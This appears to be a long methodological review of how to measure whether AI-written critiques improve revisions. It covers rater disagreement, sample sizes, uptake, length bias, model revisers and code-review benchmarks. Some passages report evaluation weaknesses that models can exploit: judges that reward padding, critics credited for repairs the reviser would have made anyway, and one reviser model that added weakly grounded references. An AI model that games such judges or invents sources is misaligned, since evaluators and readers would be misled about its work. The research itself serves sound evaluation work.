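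Disagreement between raters can be the largest source of variance in their scores. At NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference, Goldberg and colleagues collected 24,638 evaluations of peer reviews. When two evaluators had scored the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, leaving out ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The team's model of the overall scores implies that, for evaluators who hadn't handled the paper before, about 34% of the variance came from the quality of the review, 15% from some evaluators being harsher than others, and 50% from individual reactions to particular reviews.

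Detailed marking criteria make human marks more consistent, but not always consistent enough to use. In the economics trial by Lu and colleagues, teaching assistants met weekly to agree on standards, but their marks still varied so much that the researchers used a language model's scores instead.

### The same feedback with different revisers

Patchan and Schunn randomly assigned students either stronger or weaker classmates as reviewers, and the results depended a good deal on the reviser. The 189 students wrote three-page papers on whether a news site had reported a study accurately, and the researchers used test scores and grades to divide them into stronger and weaker writers. The table covers criticisms of high-level matters such as clarity and argument. Its last column is calculated from the published figures.

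| Writer | Reviewers | Criticisms acted on | Share of those changes that improved the paper | Improvements per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 38% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Weaker | Stronger | 27% | 20% | 0.7 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 29% | 22% | 0.6 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 33% | 29% | 1.2 |

Across all students, stronger and weaker reviewers each led to an average of just under one improvement per paper. A trial that compared only those averages would have found no difference, even though weaker writers did noticeably better with weaker reviewers. The differences for stronger writers could have been due to chance, and Patchan and Schunn describe the effects as fairly small. They suggest that stronger reviewers' comments may have been too advanced for weaker writers. A sophisticated critic's comments could also be too advanced for novices.

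The writer also mattered much more than the reviewer. Differences between writers accounted for 43% of the variation in how often students acted on high-level criticisms, and differences between reviewers accounted for 7%. The rest was variation between individual reviews. All the reviewers were students, so the gap between good and bad critics could be wider in a more varied group, but researchers who compare critics are still trying to measure the smaller of the two effects.

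The experiment also shows that criticisms with higher uptake can produce less improvement. Students acted on 32% of high-level criticisms and 41% of low-level ones, such as comments on word choice. About a quarter of the high-level changes improved the paper, compared with about 1% of the low-level changes. However, the criteria for improvement concerned flow, argument and insight, so correcting a word was unlikely to count as an improvement.

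### How many revisers a trial needs

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The second figure is the trial's power. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, offered a rule for these settings that is short enough to memorise. In terms of Cohen's d, it is

revisers per group ≈ 16/d².

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the 5% two-sided test and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 90% power, the 16 becomes 21.

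If each person spends an hour revising, two raters spend 15 minutes each on the result, and everyone is paid $40 an hour, each case costs $60. The rating time is realistic, since the expert who checked 60 essays for Lu and colleagues needed over 13 hours, or about 13 minutes each. Experienced programmers or scientists would charge much more.

| Effect to detect (d) | Revisers per group | Total cases | Hypothetical cost |
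|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | $7,680 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 | $48,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 | $192,000 |

The middle row is about the effect size Meyer's team found when comparing AI comments with an instruction to revise. The last row is a plausible gap between two good critics. If one critic improves reports by 0.2 and a rival by 0.3, the rival's gain is 50% larger, but a trial comparing them has to detect a difference of 0.1. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) say in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* that two active teaching methods often differ by only 0.1 to 0.3.

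When a trial is too small, even its significant results can be misleading. With 64 revisers per group and a true difference of 0.1, the chance of a significant result is about 9%. The estimate would have to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the size of the difference at least threefold, and about one in 15 significant results would favour the wrong critic. Small studies are common in related fields. Naqvi and colleagues cite a review of research on training health professionals in which the median study had 25 participants and fewer than 1% of studies had enough power to detect a small effect.

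### Revisers who ignore the critique

These figures assume that the effect is an average over everyone in the group. If only a share p of revisers respond to the critique and the others gain nothing, the average effect is p × d, and the trial needs

16/(p × d)² revisers per group.

The required sample therefore grows by a factor of 1/p², where p is the take-up rate. Take-up of 50% requires four times the sample, and take-up of 10% requires 100 times (World Bank, *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*).

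In the ICLR trial, Thakkar and colleagues estimated a difference in update rates of about 17 percentage points. If 17% of revisers respond, the average effect is 17% of the effect on those who do, and detecting it takes about 35 times as many revisers. A critique that improves responders' work by d = 0.5 then has an average effect of 0.085, and a trial needs about 2,200 revisers per group instead of 64. With the intention-to-treat difference of 13 points, the multiplier is 59 instead of 35.

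The preprint trial by Wang and colleagues is an extreme case, with about one extra revision for every 200 papers. Even if each extra revision improved a paper by half a standard deviation, a trial would need over 2.5 million papers per group to detect the average improvement. Theirs had about 31,000 in total, enough to detect the extra revisions but far too few to detect an improvement in average quality.

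The inverse-square rule assumes that the gain per responder stays the same as more people respond. If the people who respond first have the most to gain, persuading the rest to respond will help less than the rule predicts.

Analysts can rarely recover the lost power afterwards. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* explains that doing so usually requires untestable assumptions about how people who comply differ from those who don't. It recommends planning for a larger sample instead, perhaps with a check partway through on how many people are complying. Researchers can also wait to randomise until a writer has opened the page for revising. This excludes many people who would never have looked at a critique, but the result then applies only to writers who open the page.

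A larger sample won't help if people in the control group get comments elsewhere, for instance by pasting their drafts into a chatbot. The trial then compares the critic with a mixture of no feedback and other critics. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* makes the same point about patients who get the other group's treatment.

### Getting more from each reviser

Researchers can remove some of the noise by adjusting for the quality of the first draft. If ρ is the correlation between draft and revision scores, *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* gives the adjusted sample size as

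n(adjusted) = n × (1 − ρ²).

The standard deviations published by Lu and colleagues imply a correlation of just under 0.5 in the economics course. At 0.5, the hypothetical budget's 800 cases fall to 600, but two raters must also score each draft, which raises the cost per case to $80 and the total back to $48,000. With a correlation of 0.7, the trial would need only 408 cases and cost about $33,000. Adjusting for draft scores saves more money if the drafts already have grades.

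Subtracting the draft score from the revision score is less efficient than adjusting for the draft score. If both scores have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, this equals the variance of the revision scores alone, and at lower correlations it is larger. *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* (Clifton, Birks and Clifton, 2018) uses results from an earlier trial to show that the choice of method changes the sample size a study needs. Whichever method researchers choose, they shouldn't adjust for anything the critique could have affected, such as uptake or time spent revising, because that can hide part of the critique's effect.

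A crossover design, like the one in the economics trial, removes more noise by comparing each person's two revisions. If r is the correlation between the same person's two revision scores, the total number of people needed is about

16 × (1 − r)/d².

For d = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this design needs 200 people and 400 revisions, which halves the hypothetical cost to $24,000. The design fails when the first critique affects the second task. Suppose a critique adds three points to the current report and teaches the writer something worth one point on the next. Half of the control reports then come from writers who have already learned from a critique, so the estimated effect falls from 3 points to 2.5. This is a problem when evaluating critics that are meant to help people learn.

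More raters reduce disagreement, with diminishing returns. If R is the reliability of one rating, meaning the share of its variance that reflects real quality, then the average of k ratings has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

The model fitted by Goldberg and colleagues implies a reliability, R, of about 0.34 for one outside evaluator, 0.51 for two and 0.68 for four. The required sample is inversely proportional to reliability, so at the hypothetical prices, a trial with two, three or four raters per revision would cost about the same, and one with a single rater would cost about a quarter more. If one rating had a reliability of 0.8, paying for a second rater would waste money. The formula assumes that raters err independently. Giving each rater the same number of revisions from each group also helps, because it keeps a harsh rater from putting one critic at a disadvantage.

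When researchers assign whole classes or teams to a critic, people in the same group tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. To correct for this, the researchers multiply the sample by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of people in each group and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike they are. Lu and colleagues planned for 350 students, but assigned conditions to 11 teaching assistants and their classes, with about 32 students each. With an ICC of 0.05, the design effect would be about 2.6, and in an ordinary two-group trial their 354 students would provide only as much information as about 140 independent ones. Swapping the conditions for the second assignment removed much of this problem, because each assistant worked both with and without AI.

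The correction can't make up for having very few classes in a trial. With an ICC of 0.05, even a very large class provides no more information than 20 independent students, so researchers need to add classes rather than enlarge them.

### Biases that raters share

Averaging more ratings doesn't remove a bias that most raters share. Goldberg and colleagues tested one such bias by padding ten peer reviews from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated headings and summaries, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions, taking care not to add anything useful. Each of 458 evaluators saw either the original or the padded version of one review.

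The padded reviews scored an average of 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the originals. In a random pair of ratings, one for each version of the same review, the padded version would score higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to d = 0.5, more than most of the critiques in the trials achieved. The bias was strongest for coverage, understandably, since a longer review looks as if it covers more.

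Few critiques triple the length of a piece of work. If the bias grew steadily with length, the 80 words that the average updated review gained in the ICLR trial would add about 0.09 points, or 0.08 standard deviations. That could still explain most of a 0.1 gap between two good critics if one encouraged people to write more.

Adjusting for length can remove some of the real improvement from the scores. When the librarian adds the number of survey respondents, for example, the report gets both longer and better. A more direct check is to include a few padded copies among the reports and see how raters score them. *WarrantScore* (2026) uses a similar check for automatic measures of review quality, with lengthened versions of 1,000 reviews.

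People with a stake in the work have other biases. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of ratings in which the same author rated a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same paper. The paired reviews were similar in length, and other evaluators gave them similar scores. Authors still rated the favourable ones 1.4 points higher on average. Random assignment balances this bias between groups unless the critic makes reviews more or less favourable.

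### Selecting weak drafts

Developers may want to test a critic on the drafts that need the most help. But a draft can score badly because it is weak, because the rater was harsh, or both, so a group of low-scoring drafts includes more than its share of unlucky ones. Their scores will tend to rise when someone else marks them, an effect called regression to the mean. If the average draft scores μ and one rating has reliability R, drafts that scored x the first time will score, on average,

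μ + R(x − μ)

the second time. With an average of 60 and a reliability of 0.5, drafts that first scored 40 would average 50 on re-marking, without a word having changed. A before-and-after comparison would credit the critic with those ten points.

A control group drawn from the same weak drafts solves the problem, because its scores rise by the same amount. Without one, researchers can use the first score only to select drafts, then have new raters score those drafts again to set the baseline. This corrects for harsh raters but not for writers who had a bad day and would probably have done better on a second attempt without help.

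Regression to the mean can also make a critic seem especially good for weak writers. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that the change in a score is always correlated with the starting score, usually negatively. In the economics trial, after adjustment for the kind of feedback and other factors, a first draft score ten points lower was associated with a final draft score only 5.6 points lower. Weaker drafts therefore gained more, but they also had more room to improve. To find out whether a critic helps weak writers more, researchers have to measure its effect against a control in both weak and strong writers, then compare the two effects. Detecting a difference between them takes about four times as many revisers as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

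### Using a scored subsample to calibrate uptake

A company with a deployed critic doesn't have to pay its users to revise. It can record uptake for everyone and pay raters to score only a random subsample. Let N be the number of revisions with uptake records, n the number that raters score, and f(U) the quality predicted from uptake, using the scored cases. The estimated average quality for one critic is then

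average of f(U) over all N + average of [Y − f(U)] over the n scored cases,

where Y is the raters' score. The second term corrects the predictions where they are too high or too low. The company does this separately for each critic and compares the results.

The size of the reduction depends on how well uptake predicts quality. When N is much larger than n, the number of ratings needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between uptake and quality. In the eRevise essays, the number of reasoning revisions had a correlation of 0.30 with improvement. With that correlation, the company would need 364 ratings per critic instead of 400, which hardly justifies the extra work. A correlation of 0.8 would cut the number to 144.

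The subsample has to be random. The ICLR raters saw only reviews whose writers had used most of the suggestions they received, so the raters' judgements couldn't calibrate the other reviews. The company also needs new ratings for each new critic, because reusing the old predictions would bring back the surrogate paradox. The method can't reduce the number of ratings for a no-feedback control group, because that group has no comments to act on and so no uptake to record.

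## Language models as substitutes for human revisers

A language model can revise a thousand reports overnight for far less than human revisers would cost. Unlike a person, it can also revise the same draft twice without remembering the first attempt, once with a critique and once without. Researchers can therefore compare Y(1) with Y(0) for a single draft, although they need to average over many drafts because a model's revisions vary by chance. The average difference is the quality gain for that model, which may not predict the gain for human revisers.

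### Ratings and revisions at OpenAI

Saunders and colleagues ran an early version of this test with models that summarised one aspect of a text. They first asked people whether each critique was valid and helpful. People found the best model's critiques helpful more often than those from models not trained to criticise, but less often than those written by humans.

In one study, models revised their own summaries with and without a critique. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the revision named the game, Minecraft. Summaries appeared to improve more when models revised them with a critique than without one, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Small models improved their summaries little or not at all, with or without a critique.

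The advantage also depended on how much computing the control received. When the model wrote eight revisions without a critique and kept the one it considered least open to criticism, the result was at least competitive with critique-guided revision, and possibly better. A model revising without a critique therefore needs as much computing as one revising with a critique, just as the librarian without comments needs the same hour.

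### Following a critique and benefiting from it

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured uptake and quality gain separately on 1,000 writing tasks from the WritingBench benchmark. One model judge scored each critique without seeing the revision. It also scored adherence, meaning how fully the revision carried out the critique. WritingBench's automatic evaluator scored the draft and the revision, and the quality gain was the difference between the two scores.

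The researchers replaced either the critic or the reviser with a larger model and kept everything else the same. The table shows how each score changed on a ten-point scale. Model sizes are in billions (B) of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model replaced | Held fixed | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Reviser, Qwen3-4B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
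| Critic, 8B to 32B | Reviser, Qwen3-8B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Reviser, Qwen3-32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Reviser, Llama-3.2-3B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Reviser, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Reviser, 4B to 32B | Critique by Qwen3-32B | Same | +1.30 | +0.38 |
| Reviser, 8B to 32B | Critique by Qwen3-32B | Same | +1.00 | +0.31 |
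| Reviser, 3B to 70B | Critique by Llama-3.3-70B | Same | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Reviser, 8B to 70B | Critique by Llama-3.3-70B | Same | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Larger critics wrote better critiques in every comparison, but raised the gain by only 0.09 points on average. In the first two rows, the larger critic had lower uptake but a higher gain, so the two measures would lead a developer to choose different critics. The differences in gain are small, though, and the published table gives no margins of error.

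One pair of critiques suggests why adherence can fall. The first, from an 8B critic, recommended adding a rival character to a martial-arts story and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the reviser made most of these changes. The second, from a 32B critic, recommended a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue, and the same reviser carried out only fragments of it. The judge scored the second critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but adherence to it was much lower (3.50 against 8.75). Kim and colleagues picked this case because it showed the pattern, so it doesn't indicate how common the pattern is.

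Replacing the reviser had a larger effect, averaging 0.39 points. But the gain here is the change in quality from draft to revision, so it includes improvements the reviser would have made without a critique. These cancel out when only the critic differs, but not when the reviser differs, because a 32B model would probably improve a 4B model's draft more than a smaller reviser would, even without comments. Showing that larger revisers benefit more from a critique would require having them revise without one as well.

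A second experiment included that control, but only for one reviser, Qwen3-8B, which revised its drafts with different kinds of feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Before-and-after change | Gain over no critique |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0 |
| The same general advice for every text | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| A critique of a different text | 0.55 | −0.42 |
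| Critique by gpt-oss-120B, an untrained but much larger critic | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| Critic trained to write good critiques | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| Critic trained to produce better revisions | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| Critic trained on critique, adherence and improvement together | 2.78 | 1.81 |

The best critic looks less than twice as good as gpt-oss-120B when measured by before-and-after change, but it is about three and a half times as good when measured by quality gain. The second row shows the placebo, general writing advice, which few of the human trials included. It barely helped this reviser. It might help an inexperienced pupil more, since a model has presumably already been trained on most general writing advice.

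To train the best critic, the researchers had it write four critiques of each draft and had the same model revise the draft using each one. A judge gave each attempt a single score based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, the reviser followed it and the intended aspect improved. Training favoured critiques that scored above the average of the four. This is a better target than the authors' promises used to train GoodPoint. But the judge never saw a revision made without a critique, so a critic could still earn credit for repairs that the reviser would have made anyway, as critic C did.

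All these adherence scores and gains come from model judges. Kim and colleagues checked the training scores by having a model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, score 800 revisions of the same kind. Leaving out ties, the two judges agreed on 77.9% of pairs, but they could make the same mistakes. People did the judging only after training, when three students compared the models' texts for 50 prompts. They preferred the model trained with the best critic's help on 42 prompts and the original model on three. This supports the training method but doesn't check the adherence scores or the gains in the tables.

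### Repairs that model judges miss

Model judges can be poor at recognising the improvements that feedback brings. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted faults in good answers to 500 difficult questions, making four faulty versions of each answer. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models revised the faulty versions with and without simulated user feedback explaining how to fix them. The models also revised 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's actual reply.

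A judge model, shown the feedback, decided whether each of the two revisions had fixed the fault. The same model then compared the revisions without the feedback. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the fault and the other one didn't.

| Reviser and faults | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
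| Gemini 3 Flash, planted | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(One passage in the paper gives lower rates for Qwen3-8B on planted faults, 42.7% and 77.9%. The figures here come from its tables.)

Feedback helped both models, but counting repairs would exaggerate its effect. Assuming the models would still have fixed with feedback everything they fixed without it, about nine in ten of Gemini's repairs to planted faults and about six in ten of Qwen's needed no comment. Telling the models only that something was wrong raised repair rates by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen, about a third of the gain from a full explanation.

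The judge's preferences would have led to the opposite conclusion for Gemini. Across all of Gemini's revisions of planted faults, the judge preferred the version without feedback 37.8% of the time and the version with feedback 27.2%, with the rest tied. Revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which the judge seems to have favoured. The judge also missed many repairs that it could recognise when told what to look for. An evaluation based on such preferences could show a negative quality gain for comments that led to serious errors being fixed.

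The results for real conversations are less certain. People agreed well with the judge about whether revisions had fixed planted faults (kappa 0.81), but poorly about real ones (0.24). Some of the "repaired" versions that the judge did not choose may not have been repaired. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried having people compare whole answers, but their length and range of subjects made this very hard.

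### Using tests to check repairs to code

When the revised work is code, researchers can run it instead of relying on a judge. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* with a test set called c-CRAB. They had a language model turn each suitable human review comment from real pull requests into an automatic test. The test had to fail on the code under review and pass on the later version in which the programmer had addressed the comment. To score an AI reviewer, they give its comments to a coding agent, which revises the code without seeing the tests, and then run the tests on the revised code.

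Of 1,313 comments, 481 produced a working test. The researchers then gave the coding agent the original human comment behind each test and kept only the 234 tests it could pass with that help. This makes it fairer to blame the review when the agent fails. However, the agent, acting as the reviser, failed about half of the 481 tests even with the comment on which the test was based.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Tests passed | Tests passed per 100 comments |
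|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 5.6 |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 4.3 |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 10.3 |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 14.5 |

The last column is calculated from the published totals. Claude Code passed the most tests, but Codex passed far more per comment that a programmer would have to read. The scores date from March 2026, and the companies have since released stronger models. *CR-Bench-v2* (November 2026) found that the best review agents it tested detected only about a third of known defects, though it used models as judges and nobody revised the code.

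A review tool's comments can be useful even if its c-CRAB score is low, because the benchmark gives no credit for valid problems that the human reviewer didn't raise. Two of the researchers read 92 of the tools' comments and considered 84% of them useful. The benchmark can also penalise a different solution to the same problem. In one case, a human reviewer wanted a database field with no length limit, while Claude Code suggested a higher limit. The agent followed Claude Code's suggestion and failed because the test looked for the unlimited field by name. About 82% of the tests inspect the code's text or structure in this way. On the 42 tests that check what the code does, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent all scored 38.1%, so their overall scores differ only because of the structural tests.

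Zhang and colleagues also report no run in which the agent revised the code without a review. All the tests fail before revision, so the pass rate may include tests the agent would have passed if told only to improve the code. It is hard to guess how many, because results on unaided revision differ. Gemini fixed most planted faults unaided, but in a small comparison in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), a model that had solved 33 of 44 selected coding tasks had 32 solved after an ordinary review of its own work. *Trace2Eval* (2026) includes the missing control in its design, with an agent that revises the same starting code using only the original request.

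Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good code. Four maintainers of open-source projects judged 296 AI-written pull requests for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), and they would not have merged many of those that passed the tests.

### Whether model revisers behave like people

In *Closing the Loop*, Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024) compared simulated revisions with real ones. They collected 363 essays from an economics course, each with the writer's revision and comments from three other students. They trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 to produce a student's revision from the draft and a merged version of the comments. For ten essays, one person counted the changes that followed the comments and those that went beyond them.

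| Reviser | Changes that followed the comments | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Real students | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, three settings | 1.1 to 3.6 | 1.3 to 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5, three settings | 1.6 to 1.9 | 0.5 to 2.0 |

The settings control how random the model's output is. With more randomness, Llama made more changes, both requested and unrequested, while GPT-3.5 mostly added unrequested ones. The students followed more of the comments than either model did at any setting, and GPT-4 scored the students' revisions higher.

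This result goes against the assumption that models comply more than people do. But ten essays and one coder are weak evidence, and both models are now old and were trained to imitate students rather than to follow instructions. The students also saw three separate reviews, which may have made repeated points harder to ignore.

Nair and colleagues then trained a critic using the Llama simulator and tested it mainly on the GPT-3.5 one, so that the critic couldn't succeed just by exploiting one simulator's quirks. This was a sensible precaution, but it can't reveal ways in which both simulators differ from students.

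In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) used two very small models as stand-ins for students, on the grounds that weak writers have more to gain from feedback. Education experts compared pairs of essays revised by one of these models and preferred the essay revised with higher-rated feedback 70.3% of the time. This result supports the automatic ratings of the feedback, but it doesn't show that students would have revised in the same way, since a small model may write as badly as a struggling student for different reasons. Chu and colleagues say that tests with real students are still necessary.

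Current models told to revise probably comply more than most people do. Kim and colleagues instructed the reviser to use the critique and return a full revision, so it couldn't ignore the feedback as many pupils do. Researchers can give a model more freedom, as in *ExecCritic* (2026), where a coding agent may submit its work despite a failed test if it concludes that the test is wrong. But a model may reject a comment for different reasons than a busy programmer would.

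A model can also give the fifteenth comment as much attention as the first, so a test with model revisers favours critics that comment a lot. People get tired reading and checking comments, and some will stop before they reach the important one.

Errors that the model would fix without a critique bias the test in the other direction. If a strong model would correct the librarian's faulty total anyway, a comment about the total doesn't improve the model's revision, even though the librarian might have missed the error. A weaker model leaves more errors for the critic to help fix, but it may fail to carry out good advice.

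Some comments call for facts that aren't in the draft, such as the Sunday wage figures that the librarian lacked, and a model might invent them. One revision that Kim and colleagues examined came close to this. The critic had asked for named recent studies in a report on quantum computing, and the reviser added references that the researchers described as weakly grounded.

These differences might partly cancel out in an average, but they affect different critics by different amounts. A critic's usefulness depends even on which model does the revising. Kim and colleagues trained three critics, each for a different model, and used each critic's feedback to help train Qwen3-8B as a writer. Qwen3-8B's score rose by 3.63 points with the critic made for it, and by 2.75 and 2.29 with the other two. A critic developed with model revisers could lose at least as much of its benefit when people do the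 revising.

### Testing the substitute

A validation study would need several critics and two sets of revisers, one of humans and one of models. Both sets would revise the same drafts with the same critiques, except that some revisers in each set would receive no critique. Human raters would then score all the revisions without knowing who or what had produced them, because a model judge could miss the repairs that the study was meant to detect.

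Developers mainly want to know which critic is better, so the study should compare how the two kinds of reviser rank the critics. The no-critique groups show whether any of the critics helps at all, and how much each kind of reviser fixes without a critique. They don't affect the ranking, because subtracting the same number from every critic's score leaves the order unchanged.

The study needs critics of similar quality but different character, such as one that corrects sentences and one that challenges arguments. Including a few hopeless critics would make the human and model rankings agree too easily, because almost any reviser would reveal that a critique of the wrong essay is useless. Three critics are too few, because a random ranking would have a one in six chance of matching the human ranking exactly. With five critics, the chance is one in 120.

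Noise in the human results also limits how well the rankings can agree. Suppose two critics really differ by d = 0.1. With 100 human revisers per critic, the average human scores would put the two in the wrong order about 24% of the time, so even a perfect simulator would appear to fail on about a quarter of such pairs. With 400 revisers per critic, the figure falls to about 8%. Researchers could estimate this limit by randomly splitting the human revisers in half and checking how often the two halves rank the critics in the same order.

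Developers would also have to choose which outcome they want to improve. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, had one model revise websites using critiques from several sources, including people who had used the sites and a model that had only read the code. After revisions to sites written by a model called Inkling, an agent could complete 86% of its tasks when the critiques came from the code-reading model and 83% when they came from people's written comments. But when the researchers used the revisions to train Inkling to write new sites, the order reversed, and the figures were 71.7% for the code-reading model's critiques and 75.5% for people's comments. The differences are modest, but the order also reversed for a second model. Developers who want to help someone revise might therefore need a different critic from those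 who want training data.

A successful validation would apply only to similar tasks, people and models. Without feedback, Gemini fixed 86% of planted faults and Qwen3-8B fixed 49%, so replacing the reviser with a newer model could change which comments appear useful, even if the critics and people stayed the same.
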